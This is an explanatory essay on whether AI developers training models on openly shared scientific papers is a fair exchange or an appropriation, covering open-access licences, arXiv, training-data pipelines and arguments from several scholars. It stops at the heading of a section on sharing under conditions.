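# Who gains when AI models are trained on shared scientific work

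## What researchers share and what AI developers do with it

Scientific papers are among the texts that developers of large AI models most want for training. Researchers put papers, proofs, data and code online, where anyone can read them for free. AI companies and institutes copy this material in bulk, train models on it, and sell the models or give them away. Many users are researchers, some of whom pay for a tool that learned from their own work. Scientists, librarians, publishers and AI companies disagree about whether this is fair.

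In this debate, a contributor is anyone whose paper, proof, dataset, code or explanation becomes training material. A developer is a company or institute that trains a large AI model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting or solving its training material. In the basic version, the model predicts the next word of a text, and a program adjusts the numbers to make the correct word more likely next time. After training on trillions of words, the model can write, translate and do mathematics.

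### Why scientists give their results away

Unlike novelists, scientists usually earn nothing from their readers. The classic explanation of why they publish anyway comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which describes four norms that scientists hold one another to. One of these, which he called "communism", is the common ownership of findings. Because every result rests on earlier ones, it belongs to the community, and the discoverer has no special right to decide who uses it. The discoverer keeps only recognition, in the form of colleagues' esteem and perhaps a law named after them, such as Boyle's law.

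Merton concluded from this that scientists will fight over who was first, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus, because being first is their only claim to the one kind of property they have. He also concluded that they must publish, since nobody can credit a result that nobody has seen. Merton noted that later judges admired the talent of the eighteenth-century chemist Henry Cavendish but disapproved of his keeping important discoveries to himself.

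Recognition also brings researchers income indirectly, because universities hire and promote people based on what they have published and how often others cite it, and funders look at the same record. Being first matters enough that people in AI now post their ideas before they know whether the ideas are right, "like a cheap patent for priority", as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) puts it.

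Merton's norm offers little guidance on AI training. Under the norm, findings belong to everybody, including AI companies. The scientist keeps only recognition, but someone who learns a theorem from a chatbot may never see the name of the person who proved it.

The internet made it cheap to follow the norm of sharing research. In February 2002, sixteen researchers, librarians and publishers named and defined the practice in the Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Read the Declaration*. They defined a paper as open access if it is free on the public internet and anyone may download it, copy it, "pass them as data to software", or use it for any other lawful purpose. Authors can still object if somebody distorts their work, and anyone who uses it should give them proper credit.

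So the definition covered machines twenty years before chatbots, but it is less clear how much can be inferred from that phrase. Decker, a professor of strategy at Birmingham Business School, argued in a 2025 essay for the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that the movement's founders had human readers in mind. She wrote that text mining had come up as a possible use, but that nobody foresaw large language models.

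People use "open" in two senses. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, separate material that anyone can download from material whose licence lets anyone reuse, change and share it. The most common licence of the second kind for research is CC BY, a standard Creative Commons licence that permits any reuse, including commercial reuse, if the user credits the author. Variants forbid commercial use (CC BY-NC) or altered versions (CC BY-ND). Many free papers have no such licence. Most authors on arXiv, the largest server for papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, choose a default licence that lets arXiv distribute the paper but gives no rights to anyone else. "Open work" here means research that anyone may read without paying, whatever its licence permits. Whether training needs a licence at all depends on copyright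 law, and the answer differs between countries.

### One paper's path into a model

A mathematician at a public university might spend two years proving a theorem, while the public pays the mathematician's salary and perhaps a grant. The proof builds on a few dozen earlier papers, all free to use, as the new theorem will be.

When the proof is ready, the mathematician posts it on arXiv as a preprint, a paper that no journal's referees have yet reviewed. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalls how the server began. In the 1980s the big physics institutes mailed their preprints only to friends. Joanne Cohn, a young string theorist, then began emailing new papers around, and in the summer of 1991 Paul Ginsparg wrote scripts overnight to automate her list. Volunteer moderators still look over submissions. arXiv received 42,000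 new papers in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

A mathematician pays nothing to post a paper on arXiv and gets readers and a dated public claim to the theorem. arXiv left Cornell University in 2026 to become an independent non-profit. Member organisations, donors and three philanthropic funders cover its costs, and the three funders have promised $17.2 million over three to five years (Boboris, 2026).

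Developers then collect the work with crawlers, programs that visit web pages one after another and save copies. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The archive is large but incomplete. Its crawler favours sites that many other sites link to, and a growing number of sites block it (Mozilla Foundation, 2024).

A developer hardly needs to crawl arXiv, because the server offers its papers for bulk download as PDFs and as LaTeX, the typesetting code in which mathematicians write. According to arXiv's *Bulk Access Overview*, a commercial project need not sign an agreement. arXiv asks developers to send word when their product launches and encourages anyone who profits from the collection to become a sponsor, though sponsorship is "completely optional". It does object to robots downloading everything from the main site, and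 its page *Robots Beware* (1994) cites the "very real cost to us" in bandwidth. The developer therefore gets a copy while arXiv bears some of the expense. The mathematician who wrote the paper most likely never hears of the copying, and could have avoided it only by not posting. Kathleen DeLaurenti (2025), in *Open Access Publishing and AI*, a guide for authors at Johns Hopkins University, tells them that they cannot keep open papers out of training.

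Most companies don't disclose how they turn papers into training data. The best public account is *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. The institute's crawler, which targeted academic sites and paper repositories, gathered 238 million different PDFs. It followed sites' rules for crawlers and did not go behind paywalls. Software then converted the PDFs to plain text and discarded spam and files in languages other than English, which left 160 million documents. Removing near-duplicates left 156 million, and removing documents with private information, such as bank statements, left 148 million. A final filter dropped, among other things, files made up largely of tables or numbers, which left 108 million.

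The institute combined these and other sources into a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6% of the mix and ordinary web pages 76%. A separate set of arXiv papers, kept in LaTeX so that the model would learn mathematical notation, made up 0.86%. The mix held more than twice as many arXiv tokens as the collection they came from, so much of this material was repeated during training. A thirty-page proof might come to 25,000 tokens, or about four billionths of the mix if it appeared only once.

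Scientific papers contain much less text than the web, but *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly licensed text, states that scientific writing improves a model's ability to reason. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports that nearly all the large training collections include scholarly text. Developers are also finding ways to get more out of each paper. For *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026), researchers took 1.8 million arXiv papers, published only as finished text, and had a model reconstruct how someone might have written each one. They then used the reconstructions as training data.

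The developer first trains the model on text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. The developer, rather than the mathematician, provides these examples and the engineers, chips and electricity for all of the training.

Some months later the mathematician opens a chatbot, on a monthly subscription or the university's account, and asks about a lemma from a neighbouring field. The answer is quick and clear, and may well draw on papers by colleagues in the same department. The mathematician might even get a decent explanation of the theorem from the original preprint. The developer receives the fee and, depending on the settings, the conversation. Researchers whose papers were used to train the model receive no payment, and are cited only if the chatbot supplies a citation. Papers are used in the same way to train Olmo 3, but there is no fee because the institute gives the public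 both the model and its training data.

### Published, purchased and typed in

Researchers' work reaches AI developers as three kinds of input, each by a different route, but people arguing about "training on researchers' work" often don't distinguish them. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on, and the template described in the European Commission's *General FAQ* has separate entries for the three.

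Crawlers find the work that researchers publish. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists academic, research and patent repositories among the most relevant sites its crawler visited. The equivalent entry in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "math sites".

AI developers license or buy some work. Anthropic reports commercial licences with rightsholders and some "acquired physical texts". OpenAI describes partnerships that can include access to archives closed to the public, but says it does not seek partnerships solely for data that is already public. The proof that the mathematician posted for free will therefore very likely earn nothing. The journal version may still earn something, but DeLaurenti points out that if the mathematician signed over the copyright, the publisher can decide on any AI deal and whether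 authors get a share.

Usage data is what people type or upload when they use an AI product. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, depending on each user's settings. Anthropic may train on chats in the consumer version of Claude unless the user turns off the setting that allows it. Until September 2025, users had to turn that setting on, as Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records.

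A scientist who posts a paper has decided that it is finished and claimed it as their own work. A proof still being worked out in a chat window has not reached that point, so Merton's duty to share does not yet apply to it. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, concerns drafts of this kind, so it raises different questions from the use of open papers.

Both companies also train on synthetic data, text generated by other models, and OpenAI pays professionals to write examples. Outsiders cannot tell how much each kind of data contributes, and the mathematician cannot find out whether the proof was included. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for them.

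### What the dispute is about

Economists call a good non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. A sandwich is rival and a theorem is not. After a developer has copied the proof a thousand times, the mathematician still has it, and so does everyone else. This is why the word "theft", which comes up often, fits badly. (The server is another matter. Bandwidth is rival, and Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, ask whether the organisations that host open material are in effect subsidising AI development.)

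Contributors can lose, or fail to gain, income, credit and control. The mathematician never expected money from readers, but a company may now earn a great deal from a product that needed the papers, and Baack and colleagues observe that people get no direct benefit from having their data used in training. Credit matters more to most scientists because their jobs depend on it. As for control, an author who is glad to help students may be unhappy that a paper on the open web also helps a weapons maker.

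If posting a paper brings less recognition than it used to, or mostly helps a competitor, some researchers will post later or post less. Universities can block AI crawlers from their archives, but Authors Alliance's *Institutional Repositories and AI Scraping* warns them that this can also block scholars with their own research projects.

When a developer trains a model on work that contributors gave away and profits from the model, what, if anything, does the developer owe the contributors or the public beyond the chance to use the product?

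Some people consider training AI models on shared research a fair exchange. They say that researchers gave their work to everyone, that developers added expensive work of their own, and that researchers get back a tool worth more to them than anything they lost. Others call it appropriation, arguing that developers turn knowledge that a community built and maintains into private income, then charge that community for access. A third group wants sharing and training to continue, provided developers give something definite back, such as credit to their sources, money for upkeep or open release of the models.

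## The case that training on open research is a fair exchange

Much of the argument that training on open research is fair comes from open-access publishers, librarians and campaigners for free licences. Although some of them dislike AI companies, they defend the rule that anyone may use open work because they expect it to do more good than trying to decide who deserves access.

People who call this arrangement a fair exchange are claiming both that developers were entitled to use the work and that contributors, or the public they work for, get enough back. The first claim can be true without the second, since a company may have the right to copy a paper and still return nothing to anyone. The arguments below mostly support the first claim better than the second.

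### Researchers published open work for anyone to use

PLOS, the Public Library of Science, is a non-profit publisher whose journals have always been free to read. It requires a CC BY licence for nearly everything it publishes, and it supplies papers in a structured format that programs can easily read. In Authors Alliance's 2025 interview *AI, Open Science, and the Future of Research Integrity*, PLOS's chief executive Alison Mudditt said the New York Times lawsuit over AI training had revealed that PLOS papers were the sixth-largest set of training data.

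Mudditt wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen in March 2026 that developers had the papers "because that's precisely what CC licensing is for", and that she was relieved. She wrote that PLOS had always seen open access as a means to speed up science by getting findings to researchers, doctors and the public, and that for twenty-five years the obstacle had been the paywall. She thinks openness still serves that goal when AI models use the papers, provided that people can trust the output.

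The main objection is that the people who built open access had human readers in mind. Decker (2025), in *The Open Access AI Conundrum*, says the same of the licences. She adds that when the European Commission recommended open access in 2012, it spoke of helping small and medium-sized firms and researchers without an institution. AI companies with large venture funding are very different beneficiaries. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the licences, partly agrees. It concedes in its *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (2026) that its earlier advice "was developed for a world of reuse by people". After reviewing that advice, it still recommends choosing the most flexible licence that suits your goals.

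The objection is mostly wrong about the history. The Budapest Open Access Initiative lets any user of open papers "crawl them for indexing" and pass them to software as data, with no exception for companies. Michael Eisen, one of its sixteen signatories, signed for PLOS.

Others also considered how software might use research papers. In 2006 Clifford Lynch questioned the assumption that only humans would read the literature, one article at a time, and asked what it would take for computers to extract new knowledge and hypotheses from whole collections. Esposito (2006) sent the passage to a librarians' mailing list in *Chapter by Clifford Lynch*. The philosopher Peter Suber, another Budapest signatory, made a stronger claim in *Open Access* (2012), writing that access is for "human beings and machines". He counts summarising, translating and querying among the things software should do with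 papers, and he calls free data for such software the "ultimate promise" of open access.

A narrower objection remains. Suber wanted machines to have access because researchers work through them, and he compared the software to research assistants and personal librarians. Unlike a librarian, who hands over the paper, a chatbot may answer well enough that nobody opens it, and a company charges for the answer. Suber did expect uses that nobody could yet imagine, so the founders left room for this one, but that doesn't mean they weighed it.

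Consent is another weak point in this argument. According to the Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2002), free access should depend on the author's consent, and the initiative does not cover textbooks or most scholarly monographs, whose authors hope to earn money from them. But according to ERCIM News, funders such as the European Commission require grant holders to use a Creative Commons licence, so many authors had little choice. Other authors picked licences that forbid commercial use or, like most on arXiv, chose no open licence. The argument therefore works best for CC BY papers whose authors chose the licence, and these are only part of what developers train on.

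For CC BY papers, the argument also counts against publishers. Wiley and Elsevier have posted notices on their websites reserving AI training rights, even over these papers. Ong (2025) points out in *Open?* that the licence forbids publishers from adding such restrictions.

### Using a paper does not use it up

Defenders also point out that a theorem is non-rival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others. A columnist for Slaw, a Canadian legal site, builds on this in *Letting Our Research Run With AI Content* (2025), arguing that academic work differs from other intellectual property because restricting access does not add to its value. Researchers do not lose a sale when their work is copied into a training set.

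Molly White, who publishes a newsletter about technology, makes a similar point about Wikipedia and other freely licensed work in *Wait, not like that* (2025). A child might learn how to calculate compound interest thanks to an editor's work on a Wikipedia article. White asks whether it really matters if the child learned it from ChatGPT or from Wikipedia itself.

The premise is true of the text but not of the servers, as arXiv's bandwidth costs show. Metz's *The Cost of Open by Default in the AI Era* describes how bots on ByteDance's servers knocked out an entire application, and calls the computing costs and staff time an "infrastructure tax". In the essay *Library and Archives 101* (2026), Dave Hansen, executive director of Authors Alliance, recounts how librarians at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill tried blocking crawlers, then slowing them down, then using commercial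 firewalls. The crawlers adapted each time, partly by routing their requests through home internet connections. Wikipedia's bandwidth costs from AI crawlers have risen by roughly 50% since 2024, while human page views have fallen.

Attention is also limited. White argues that if a chatbot gives no source, its users have no reason to visit Wikipedia, where some might have become editors or donors. White calls the companies' relationship with free knowledge "vampiric" and fears that they will destroy the projects they rely on.

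But White opposes paywalls, registration walls and stricter licences, because they keep out the people the work was meant for. She accepts AI training on open work, but "under fair terms". Companies should pay for the load they put on servers, name their sources and reinvest in the projects. To enforce these terms, she would rather use contract and labour law, including collective bargaining, than expand copyright.

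Companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity already pay for structured, high-volume data feeds from Wikimedia Enterprise, a service of the foundation behind Wikipedia. This is compatible with the argument from non-rivalry, because the text stays free for everyone and the companies pay for bandwidth and engineering, which are limited.

The comparison with Wikipedia is limited because journals, unlike Wikipedia, do not recruit their authors from casual readers. If fewer people open a mathematician's paper, the more likely loss is fewer citations.

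### Models reach people whom papers do not

Suber reports that visits to the US National Library of Medicine's website rose more than a hundredfold when the library went open in 2004. He was answering publishers, who used to argue that the general public had no use for research papers, and he pointed out that nobody could measure demand while access was restricted. But a patient who wants to understand a diagnosis may still find a free paper unreadable. A model can explain it in plain words, in the patient's own language, and answer follow-up questions.

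In a debate with Decuypere in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, Imanol Schlag argued that publishers should give their content to AI developers free of charge. Schlag co-leads the language-model project of the Swiss AI Initiative, so he has an interest in free text. He said that taxpayers funded most of the research, and that AI could find connections between fields that people miss and help scientists keep up with the volume of research in their own.

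Some defenders add that people will ask chatbots questions whatever researchers do, so the chatbots should learn from good sources. In *AI and the struggle for control over research*, Waibel and Hansen ask whether readers would prefer an AI based on peer-reviewed literature or on Reddit, YouTube and 4chan. (Günter Waibel directs the California Digital Library, which serves the University of California.) Mudditt has heard the same argument from some PLOS authors. Other authors told her they don't want their work used to train AI, because of the ethics, the environmental impact or the lack of consent and attribution.

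Training a model on good papers does not guarantee good answers. Mudditt herself warns that AI systems cannot reliably distinguish a strong randomised trial from a weak observational study, or a retracted paper from a current one. A journal can mark a paper as retracted, but this does not automatically correct a model already trained on it. Systems that look up sources before they answer can do better, if their developers connect them to current ones. The flaw is too small to defeat the argument, since many of the people in question would otherwise get no explanation at all.

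Price also matters, because Suber's case for open access was that it serves everybody, without anyone having to decide who deserves it, whereas a subscription serves only those who pay. The Slaw columnist recognizes this problem and wants public access to AI to be a condition of researchers' contribution. Mathias Decuypere, who opposed Schlag in Horizons, doubts that the public will gain overall. He argues that giving research to the largest companies strengthens their control over knowledge, and that the people who took part in the studies never agreed to have their data used in training.

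Even where the argument succeeds, the benefit goes to the public. That may be what researchers want if they share Merton's view that scientific findings belong to the community, but those who hoped for recognition get nothing extra.

### Locks keep out the wrong people

The last argument is about what would happen if researchers and libraries closed their collections to AI. Hansen's main example is the University of Virginia's Archival AI Protocol, a 19-page standard for archives. It denies access to any model that cannot trace its output to its sources, and it gives the archive a claimed right to demand that a developer destroy a model. Hansen replies that organisations with legal departments could handle such rules, but almost nobody else could. Academics would obey them, while less scrupulous users would carry on because libraries cannot afford to pursue them.

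Large AI developers can buy access to paywalled papers through deals with publishers. Taylor & Francis expected to earn $75 million from AI licensing in a single year and Wiley $44 million, according to Waibel and Hansen. They conclude that an author who publishes behind a paywall does not keep the work away from AI, and only lets the publisher sell it. Universities then pay for AI tools built on their own researchers' papers. Waibel and Hansen also warn that scholars who analyse large collections by computer rely on fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying, just as AI companies do. Narrowing the rule to restrict the companies would restrict these scholars too.

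Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance* warns that a stricter licence can limit what people do with a work without stopping its use in AI, because many AI uses may fall outside copyright.

There is less evidence about small developers. Hansen makes a prediction but does not count the projects that such barriers have shut out. An archive could also let small or public projects in for free. Hansen replies that it would then have to find out who every user is and what they intend, which libraries have long refused to do, and that the line between commercial and non-commercial use is blurry. That is a good reason not to sort users by purpose. But Wikimedia's paid feeds are aimed at heavy users, and a company's bandwidth can be measured without examining its motives. Hansen's argument is therefore much stronger against locking archives than against charging for heavy use.

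Open access to papers does not put developers on an equal footing. A university group and a large company can download the same papers, but the company has far more computing power to train on them. The small group may depend on openness to keep going, yet the company may still benefit most. Even if restricting access would make matters worse, that would not mean contributors are getting a fair return now.

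### A gift or an exchange

Suppose the mathematician did choose CC BY, the developer trained lawfully, and the preprint is still free to read online. The university pays for a chatbot that explains the theorem without naming the person who proved it. The training was permitted, but it is still unclear what the mathematician got in return.

Some defenders say that AI companies owe researchers nothing. A reader who replied to Decker's essay argued that the public had already paid the researcher's salary, and that an AI company does its part by paying the same taxes as any other company. The reader added that uses authors might not love were "part of the OA bargain". Decker answered that foreign students' fees support research at business schools like hers more than British taxes do, and that the countries that pay for open research may not be the ones that profit from it. The reader's position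 is coherent, but it treats open work as a gift, so its defenders need not show that researchers get anything in exchange. Other defenders say the tools themselves are the return, and their argument depends on how much researchers gain from the tools and at what price.

The Budapest Open Access Initiative's declaration opened papers to use by software, with credit due to authors in return. According to the initiative's FAQ, authors give up payment but not their rights.

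Despite her relief, Mudditt says that even openly licensed papers lose their attribution in most AI systems, and she wants AI companies to cite and link to their sources. The licence may not require this, because, as one of her readers pointed out, its attribution clause applies when somebody republishes the words or images, while citing the source of an idea is a scholarly custom. Hansen doubts that anyone can trace a document's influence through a model, so he would focus on citing sources in its answers, where users can check claims against them. The Slaw columnist is less worried because chatbots have begun to link to sources. When asked what proportion of research is open access, Google's Gemini gave five links, one of them to a research publication.

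## The case that training on open research is appropriation

The most fully worked-out argument that developers are appropriating science is *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026). It compares AI training to enclosure, the process by which English landowners turned shared farmland into private property, mostly between 1600 and 1800. Williams accepts that copying a theorem doesn't take it away from anyone. Williams, who works at the Center for Astrophysics, run by Harvard and the Smithsonian, wrote the article for scientists who don't know the history of enclosure.

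Williams's argument has four premises. Scientists built the research literature together, as a commons that nobody owns. AI models could not exist without this and other shared material. The income from the models goes to the companies that train them. The models also flood science with bad papers, which wear out the people who check submissions. Williams concludes that AI makes it possible to enclose knowledge on a scale that used to be impractical. He thinks economic incentives favor this outcome, but he does not say it is inevitable.

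### From pastures to papers

An English commons usually belonged to a local lord, but villagers had rights to graze animals there, gather firewood or farm on a small scale. Landowners then marked off the land with hedges and ditches and took most of it for themselves. The villagers lost their access, and people displaced this way later went to work in the factories. Williams follows the historian E. P. Thompson in calling this robbery, though he grants that the commoners were already desperately poor.

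In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, but if a hundred herdsmen share the pasture, he bears only a hundredth of the damage from the extra grazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding cows until the grass is gone. Williams objects that the English commons ended because landowners took them, not because herdsmen overgrazed them.

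Hardin later limited his claim to an "unmanaged" commons. In his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he conceded that even an unmanaged commons can work while nothing is scarce. Early American colonists could hunt as much as they liked because there was plenty of game. Nobody can use up a theorem, so Hardin's argument about overuse doesn't apply to it.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied whether people who share a resource are as helpless as Hardin supposed. Her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, describes how her team screened more than 500 case studies for usable evidence. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems the team analysed, and 18 of these performed well, a better record than government agencies had. Of 44 groups of coastal fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where. The arrangements that lasted tended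 to have clear boundaries between users and outsiders and to divide costs in proportion to benefits.

Anyone may copy open research papers, and a company that downloads a million of them need not help pay for arXiv. In *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, Hess and Ostrom (2003) reserve the term "common property" for a resource that a defined group holds and can keep others out of. When nobody has the right to exclude anyone, they call it open access, and their standard example is the open sea. By these definitions, open research is closer to open access than to common property such as a village pasture.

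The distinction matters if someone alleges theft. Commoners had a right to graze their animals, and enclosure took it from them. AI companies took no such right from authors who publish under CC BY, though most arXiv authors have a better case.

Hess and Ostrom also distinguish an idea from the article that expresses it, and the article from the library or server that holds it. Hardin's reasoning does apply to servers, because each developer gets the full benefit of its own crawling and the host pays most of the cost.

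### Who built the literature, and who earns from it

Williams takes his account of how scientists built their commons from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm*, Benkler asked how scattered volunteers wrote Linux, a free operating system that competed with Microsoft's. He argued that people know their own talents better than a manager does, so the right person is more likely to find the right problem if everyone can see all the material and choose their own task. He called this peer production and considered science the most important example. Our mathematician chose the problem without orders from a boss and added the proof to a literature that no one owns.

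Benkler's theory gives Williams only limited support. Benkler thought that because information is non-rival, the only real difficulty was getting people to produce it. In his view, people who use the result without contributing do no damage, and can even help contributors by making them better known. He worried that contributors might feel like suckers if somebody else made a fortune from their work, and suspected that people would rather volunteer for NASA than for a debugging site set up by Microsoft. But he thought this effect mattered little in free software, where the leaders of major projects had earned only honour while others made billions. He left the question of how much it mattered elsewhere to research.

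AI weakens one of Benkler's reassurances, that wide use of a contributor's work helps their reputation. It helps only if users find out whose work it is, and chatbots often leave out the contributor's name.

To show that models depend on the commons, Williams cites a legal filing in which OpenAI said it could not train today's leading models without copyrighted material. He adds that competing companies all draw on the same public collections, such as Common Crawl. He also uses a cost estimate by Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel to claim that the training material accounts for most of a model's value.

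By this point, however, Williams has widened the commons from the scientific literature to the whole internet. Academic papers were only a small part of the training mix for Olmo 3, and a developer could still train a model without any, though it would probably be worse at reasoning. Scientists therefore have a claim to part of the value, but Williams doesn't try to work out how large a part.

He contrasts the trillions of dollars in revenue that AI companies hope for with the money paid to people who made the training material. He puts that money in the low billions, mostly from the settlement of about $1.5 billion in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over books. The comparison is lopsided because the revenue is hoped for and counted before costs, while the settlement is an agreed payment. It also leaves out any benefit to users. But he is right that very little money has reached contributors,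 and a settlement over books pays nothing for preprints.

Williams considers the objection that AI also adds to the commons, for instance by proving new theorems, so AI companies might be like fertiliser companies, which sell farmers something that improves the harvest. He answers that researchers, like subsistence farmers, mostly don't work for profit, whereas the companies want to make fortunes. That isn't convincing, because telescope makers profit from astronomers, who don't work for profit either, and nobody accuses the telescope makers of theft. Williams could have said instead that fertiliser companies, unlike AI companies, don't make their product out of what their customers produce.

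### The strain on reviewers

Every system of peer production needs a way to accept good contributions and reject bad ones, which science does mainly through peer review. Williams compares the current flood of machine-written submissions to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. arXiv has limited how often authors may submit, and Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with the help of language models. Williams fears that the people who check contributions will lose their enthusiasm.

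Hardin's essay fits this problem well. He described pollution as the tragedy of the commons in reverse, because people put something harmful in instead of taking something out. Someone who dumps waste in a river bears only a small part of the harm, so dumping costs them less than cleaning up. Similarly, a researcher who writes a careless paper may gain a publication, while reviewers and readers lose time. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes or parking meters, and arXiv's limits are a mild form of it. Science has long had boundaries of the kind Ostrom described, but they control what people add to the literature, not who uses it.

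The strain on reviewers is a serious problem, but it has little to do with where developers got their training data. A model trained entirely on purchased text could write just as many bad papers, and so could Olmo 3, which its makers give away. Williams includes the problem because enclosure destroyed a way of life along with a form of ownership, and he thinks AI could do the same to science. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that training on open papers is appropriation.

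### Is it enclosure if everyone can still read the papers?

Enclosure kept commoners off the land, whereas anyone can still download the mathematician's proof from arXiv. Williams concedes that AI companies have built something new and that "in a limited view, the existing commons are left untouched." But he argues that the wrong is the same even though the mechanics differ: "Common wealth is being transformed into private gain at enormous scale."

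*The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (Boyle, 2003) had already extended the idea of enclosure from land to the growth of intellectual property. A shorter essay, *Fencing off ideas* (Boyle, 2002), gives examples such as patents on genes and business methods, and new European rights over databases. It also discusses a Mr Moore, whose doctors developed a valuable cell line from his spleen. California's Supreme Court decided that Moore had no property right in the cell line but spoke approvingly of the doctors' patent. Contributors to AI training have a similar grievance, since they supplied the raw material and somebody else owns the product.

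In Boyle's examples, though, the law lets an owner stop others from using something. A developer that trains on a proof gains no right to stop anyone else from reading it or training on it. Boyle's remedy was to keep intellectual property rights narrow and leave room for fair use, which AI companies now rely on to defend their training.

Boyle also reports economic historians' argument for enclosure, which is that private owners invested in drainage and livestock, the land produced more, and fewer people starved. A defender of AI companies could accept the comparison and say that private investment has likewise made the literature more useful. Boyle answers that ideas, unlike fields, don't need private ownership to protect them from overuse. This is a good reason not to restrict access to papers, but it doesn't settle who should own an expensive model trained on them.

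For his reply to succeed, Williams has to show more than that companies profit from free knowledge, since engineers profit from calculus and film studios from Sherlock Holmes, his own example. He says AI is different because of its scale and because no company could ask everyone on the internet for consent. Scale makes the question more important, but if it is fair to learn from one free paper and charge for the results, it is hard to see why doing the same with a hundred million would be theft.

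A critic could argue that developers broke the terms on which scientists share their work. Benkler notes that professional norms require scientists to draw on the common stock of knowledge and extend it, and Merton's norm obliges them to publish what they find. A company that trains on the literature but keeps its methods and best models secret benefits from these norms without fully following them. This is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't apply to the Allen Institute for AI, which trains on the same papers and publishes the results.

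Or he could argue that contributors end up worse off. Williams writes that commercial publishers have tried for decades to make themselves indispensable to researchers, but have not fully succeeded because researchers still produced the papers. AI companies might get further. If mathematicians could no longer compete without a model that only a few companies sell, free access to papers would be worth less to those who couldn't afford the model. This would come closest to what the commoners suffered, and whether it happens depends on prices, who gets access and how good the free models are.

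### The postwar bargain

The mathematician Nestor Guillen also accuses AI companies of extraction in *It Is Time for a New Deal for Mathematics* (2026), but his argument doesn't depend on a commons. He starts from the arrangement the United States made after the Second World War, in which the government paid for research, universities carried it out, and industry was free to turn the results into products.

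Guillen associates this model with Vannevar Bush, an adviser to President Roosevelt who helped create the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of mathematics. By Guillen's account, Senator Kilgore of West Virginia proposed that the federal government fully own any patent from research it funded. Bush, a critic of Roosevelt's New Deal, firmly opposed this and won, though he conceded other points, such as letting the president appoint the NSF's director. Guillen writes that there is still no rule giving the public even part ownership of such patents.

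Guillen admits that Bush's system worked reasonably well for decades. An NSF grant supported Larry Page and Sergey Brin when they were graduate students and helped make PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, possible. The NSF also funded early work on reinforcement learning, now a standard way of training AI models, when private investors would not. But Guillen objects that once an idea reaches business, scientists lose their say in how companies use it and often get no direct benefit.

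AI companies are Guillen's extreme case. They built their power partly on mathematics that its authors gave to the public, and they now decide who may use their strongest models. Guillen writes that they make scientists sign non-disclosure agreements before sharing results from their internal models. He calls this a patronage system, in which a chosen few get access while most mathematicians get "an occasional free month of ChatGPT or Claude."

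In Guillen's view, then, the public has a claim on the companies as well as the researchers, because it paid for the research. His argument also covers reinforcement learning, which is a method for building models rather than training data. By his reasoning, companies would owe something for it even if they had never trained on a paper.

The dispute over patents applies imperfectly to mathematics. US law does not grant patents on theorems, so Kilgore's proposal would have given the public no stake in our mathematician's proof. The bargain was also American, while arXiv's authors work all over the world. A defender of Bush could say that the public did get a return through search engines, jobs and taxes. Guillen doesn't show that public ownership would have worked better, and he mentions Kilgore's bill mainly to indicate how large a change reformers should be willing to consider.

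His point about having a say is harder to answer. Even if researchers gain more from chatbots than they gave up, using one gives them no influence over what the company does next.

### What would remain if developers paid

Williams quotes a Microsoft executive who called the AI industry's behaviour "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". People who call this theft may mean that developers took the work without consent, keep the income, or are destroying a way of working. Payment would not settle all of these complaints.

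A fee would settle the objection about income if the money reached the right people. Noroozian and colleagues point out that a digital commons usually has no single owner who could receive it. In science, publishers that hold the copyright might keep most of the fee. The mathematician might prefer the money to go to arXiv or to research grants.

Payment would not resolve the complaint about consent for anyone who would have refused. Suppose a government let developers train on any paper for a fixed fee. A researcher who did not want to help a weapons maker would receive a small payment and still be helping one. Authors who freely chose CC BY have a weak complaint about consent with or without a fee. Guillen's objection would also remain, because paying suppliers doesn't normally give them a vote on how the buyer uses the goods.

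Money would do the least to preserve the way researchers work. It could pay for servers and for more people to check submissions, but it would not give researchers their old role back if machines came to write most papers. Williams thinks that people might then no longer manage the literature or even understand it. Payment could also make scientists less willing to review one another's papers for free. Benkler mentions the theory that people donate less blood once there is a market for it. Williams writes that some English villages agreed to enclosure because they hoped to profit from it, and some of them did, but they still lost their commons.

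## The case for sharing on conditions

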